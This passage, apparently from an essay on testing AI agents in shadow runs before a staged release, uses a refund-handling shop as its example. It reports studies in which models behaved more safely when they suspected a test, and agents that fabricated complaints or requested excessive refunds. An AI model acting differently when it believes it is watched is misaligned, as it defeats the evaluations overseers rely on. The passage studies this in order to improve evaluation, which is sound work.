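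A model can also behave more safely when it believes somebody is checking its conduct. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in these tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that its alignment was being evaluated. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, found a similar pattern in three open-weight models. In hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. This doesn't establish that suspicion caused the difference, and the researchers saw no systematic influence on outcomes overall.

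If suspicion did cause the difference, the size of the error would depend on how often the model became suspicious. If it suspected a test in 20% of test runs and never in live use, the measured unsafe rate would be 36% (0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 39%), close to the live rate of 39%. If it suspected a test every time, the measured rate would be 24%. A shadow run could make a candidate look safer than it is if the candidate thinks someone is grading its actions, or more dangerous if it thinks they don't matter.

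Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this reconstruction because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They still advise evaluators to treat harmful actions in a simulation as important evidence, partly because some models say they are in a simulation even in real use. A shop that finds its candidate inventing customer complaints in a shadow run should likewise investigate, even if the candidate's reasoning mentions a test.

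An unconvincing simulation also makes a leak in the block more dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that the recorder and the credentials together let through one harmful call in 1,000. If a cautious candidate attempts one such call in 1% of its runs, the expected number of real incidents in 10,000 runs is 0.1 (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.001). If a candidate that treats everything as simulated attempts one in 30% of its runs, the expected number is three. The number of incidents with a cautious agent may therefore not predict the number with a reckless one. The shop can reduce this risk by giving the candidate its ordinary production instructions.

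### Using partial evidence in a staged release

Defenders of shadow runs can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that a trial only has to predict enough to justify the next small step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places shadow mode after offline tests and simulator stress tests, and before a canary release, in which the new system handles a small share of real work. Full release comes only after the team has tested its monitoring and its ability to switch back.

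A shadow run is useful because many faults appear before the agent receives any faked reply. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for smaller companies, lists missing data, fragile connections to other software and cases that the agent needlessly passes to staff. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, adds that real requests show how often an agent meets situations unlike its tests, and whether it leaks private information. If the candidate agent asks for a $450 refund on a $45 item after reading only real data, the shop can reject it without deciding whether the stubs' replies are realistic.

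*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) gives a small example from a production system, a new monitor that looks for believable but fabricated output from an agent. In its first shadow run, the monitor raised a false alarm about a star-rating field that legitimately repeated across roughly ten content sources. Without a fix, the alarm would have recurred every day after launch. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the monitor then raised no alarms in a 26-day trial. Such a monitor is much easier to test in shadow than a refund agent, because it issues a verdict and doesn't need a reply from a payment system.

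The most direct test would be to run an agent in a blocked shadow run, release it, and compare its behaviour on similar requests. No published study from 2026 appears to have done this for an agent whose tools write. OpenAI's forecasts come closest but cover single chat responses. Hsu and Arnesen compared evaluations with production work but did not study shadow runs. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) used the earlier part of a business process log to estimate an agent's accuracy on later cases, and the estimates were within 3.4 percentage points, on average, of the agent's accuracy. That agent was simulated, so its mistakes could not change the cases that followed.

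The shop can run the missing comparison during its own canary release. Before the release, it writes down its predictions from the shadow run, such as how often the candidate will ask for a refund, for how much, and how often it will ask twice. It then randomly assigns five of its 100 daily tickets to the candidate and limits each ticket to $50 in refunds. After 20 days, the shop has 100 live cases to compare with its predictions and has paid at most $5,000 in wrong refunds.

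Suppose the candidate asked for a second refund in 4% of its shadow runs. If the live rate were also 4%, the chance of seeing no second requests in 100 live cases would be about 1.7% (0.96<sup>100</sup>). Seeing none would therefore suggest that the faked replies caused them, and the shop could correct the recorder before testing its next candidate. If the second requests continued live, the problem would be in the candidate, and the shop would have found it at small cost.

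The live cases also include what the shadow run had to leave out, such as customers who answer the candidate's emails and refunds that the bank rejects. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) recommends comparing each release with its predecessor on live traffic, because no recorded set of requests fully matches live traffic. It also recommends separating real declines from normal variation between runs. For the shop, that means comparing the candidate's tickets with those the incumbent handled in the same weeks.

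A hundred live cases are too few to reveal rare failures. By the earlier rule of 3/*n*, a clean record over 100 cases rules out only failure rates above about 3%. If the shop then raises the candidate's share to 20 tickets a day, it needs another 145 days to reach 3,000 live cases and lower that bound to 0.1%. Until then, it can keep the $50 limit and send larger refunds to staff.
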